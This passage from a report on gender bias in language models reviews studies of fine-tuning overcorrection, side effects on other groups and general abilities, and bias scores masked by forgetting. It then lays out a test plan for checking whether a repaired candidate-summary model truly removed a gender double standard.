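Fine-tuning can also push a model past equality. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, had ten models write story openings about people in 106 occupations, with 75 stories per occupation from each model. Women were the main character in at least 80% of the stories for 35 occupations, while men reached that level in only five.

The models' stories still reflected gender stereotypes about jobs. Chen and colleagues ranked the occupations from most female to most male in each model's stories, then compared the ranking with people's stereotypes and with American employment figures. For all ten models, the ranking was closer to the stereotypes than to the employment figures. The models had added women in almost every occupation but kept the occupations in the same order.

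The same thing could happen to the Marsh summaries. Raising all of Ellen's scores by 3.5 points would close the level gap but leave the double standard unchanged.

Chen and colleagues attribute the surplus of women to fine-tuning, because GPT-2 XL, an older model without it, put men in 82% of its stories. This is weak evidence, because GPT-2 XL also differs from the newer models in size, age and training data. Only a comparison of one model before and after fine-tuning could show whether fine-tuning is the cause. Rozado also found a preference for women in hiring, as did Karvonen and Marks. Overcorrection is a plausible explanation, but neither study tested it.

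Some fine-tuning data deliberately reverses stereotypes instead of balancing them. Yu and Ananiadou, for example, compared their neuron editing with low-rank fine-tuning on sentences such as "The nurse is a man" and "The guard is a woman". A model that learned too strongly from these sentences would have the opposite stereotypes.

### Effects on other groups and abilities

Training a model to reduce gender bias can make it less fair to other groups. Paraschou and colleagues trained three models on gender questions only, then tested them on questions about age, race, disability and other attributes. Overall accuracy improved for every attribute. But on questions whose correct answer is that there is too little information to tell, all three models did significantly worse when the topic was physical appearance. Llama 3.1 also did worse on those about sexual orientation and disability.

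The training and test questions came from the same benchmark, and Mistral improved partly because it learned to answer in the required format. The result about appearance is still a concern for candidate descriptions, since mentions of appearance seem to reduce support for women more than for men.

Attempts to reduce gender bias can also damage a model's general abilities. When Yu and Ananiadou switched off two neurons that had seemed important for gender bias in Llama-7B, the model's accuracy fell from 52% to 7.5% in arithmetic and from 63.5% to 31.5% in reading comprehension. Their more careful selection of 50 neurons avoided this damage, but it reduced the gender gap on one test from 0.95 to only 0.81. Low-rank fine-tuning reduced the gap to 0.63 but lowered reading comprehension by 8 points.

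Liu and colleagues trained BERT on news articles with the gendered words swapped, and its stereotype score reached the neutral value of 50. The score also reached 50 when they instead trained BERT on articles with no gendered words, which could teach it nothing about gender. This second model had apparently forgotten much of what it had learned, including stereotypes, and it was worse at judging whether sentences were positive or negative. A neutral score on a bias test can therefore result from general forgetting.

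Earlier work also found that models that had lost their stereotypes could learn them again from later training. A company that fine-tunes a repaired model on news or campaign material could therefore bring the stereotypes back.

### A test plan for a repaired summary model

Suppose a developer uses gender-swapped pairs to remove the 11-point double standard from the Marsh summaries. Testing the repair requires comparing three models: the original, the repaired one, and a control fine-tuned on the same number of dossiers without the swaps. If the control improves as much as the repaired model, the swaps weren't responsible.

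1. **Repeat the audit on new dossiers.** The names, records and wording should all be new to the model. If the double standard is still there, the repair has failed and the remaining steps are unnecessary.
2. **Change the task.** The auditor asks for biographies and debate verdicts, has the model choose between Ellen and Alan, and adds realistic context such as party and fixed search results. Only tasks in which the original model had a double standard are informative.
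3. **Look inside.** The auditor trains a probe to read how favourably the model regards something, using texts that have nothing to do with gender, such as product reviews. The probe then shows whether the refusals lower the reading more for Ellen than for Alan. Moving the activations to the midpoint of the gender direction, as Karvonen and Marks did, checks whether any difference affects what the model writes.
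4. **Train the model further.** The extra material should contain no politicians, for example summaries of product manuals. News about candidates wouldn't work, because it could teach a double standard to a model that had none.
5. **Check the costs.** These include wrong pronouns, missing "firsts", lower accuracy, more refusals and worse treatment of other groups.

The auditor should decide in advance what would count for each answer. With a bound of 2 points for a negligible difference, the results might read as follows:

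| Test | Removal | Masking |
|---|---|---|
| New summaries | Double standard within 2 points of zero | The same |
| Other tasks | Within 2 points wherever the original had a gap | Much of the original gap remains in at least one task |
| Internal assessment | The refusals move it equally for Ellen and Alan | They move it unequally, and this affects the text in some tasks |
| After unrelated training | Still within 2 points | Returns towards 11 points |

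Fine-tuning would have overcorrected if the refusals now counted against Alan more than Ellen, or if a new level gap favoured Ellen. If the refusals change both candidates' summaries equally, the auditor should still compare those changes with those in the original model's summaries of an unnamed "Candidate 1", to see whether the fine-tuned model judges both candidates by the woman's original standard, the man's or something in between.

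Mixed results are likely. If fine-tuning removes the asymmetry from biographies but not from debates, the auditor should report a partial fix and say where it worked. A difference inside the model that never affects its text matters less to voters than a gap in debate verdicts, but it is a reason to repeat the audit after every update.

Showing that fine-tuning hid the double standard takes much less testing than showing that it removed it. One task in which a large double standard remains is enough to show that the fine-tuning didn't remove it, and detecting a large difference takes far fewer dossiers than detecting a small one. Showing that the difference is within 2 points can take hundreds of dossiers for each task.

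Outside auditors can run only part of this plan on the leading commercial chatbots. They can change the task, but they can't read the activations and usually can't access the version from before the fine-tuning. The developer would have to run the internal tests or give someone else the access to do so.
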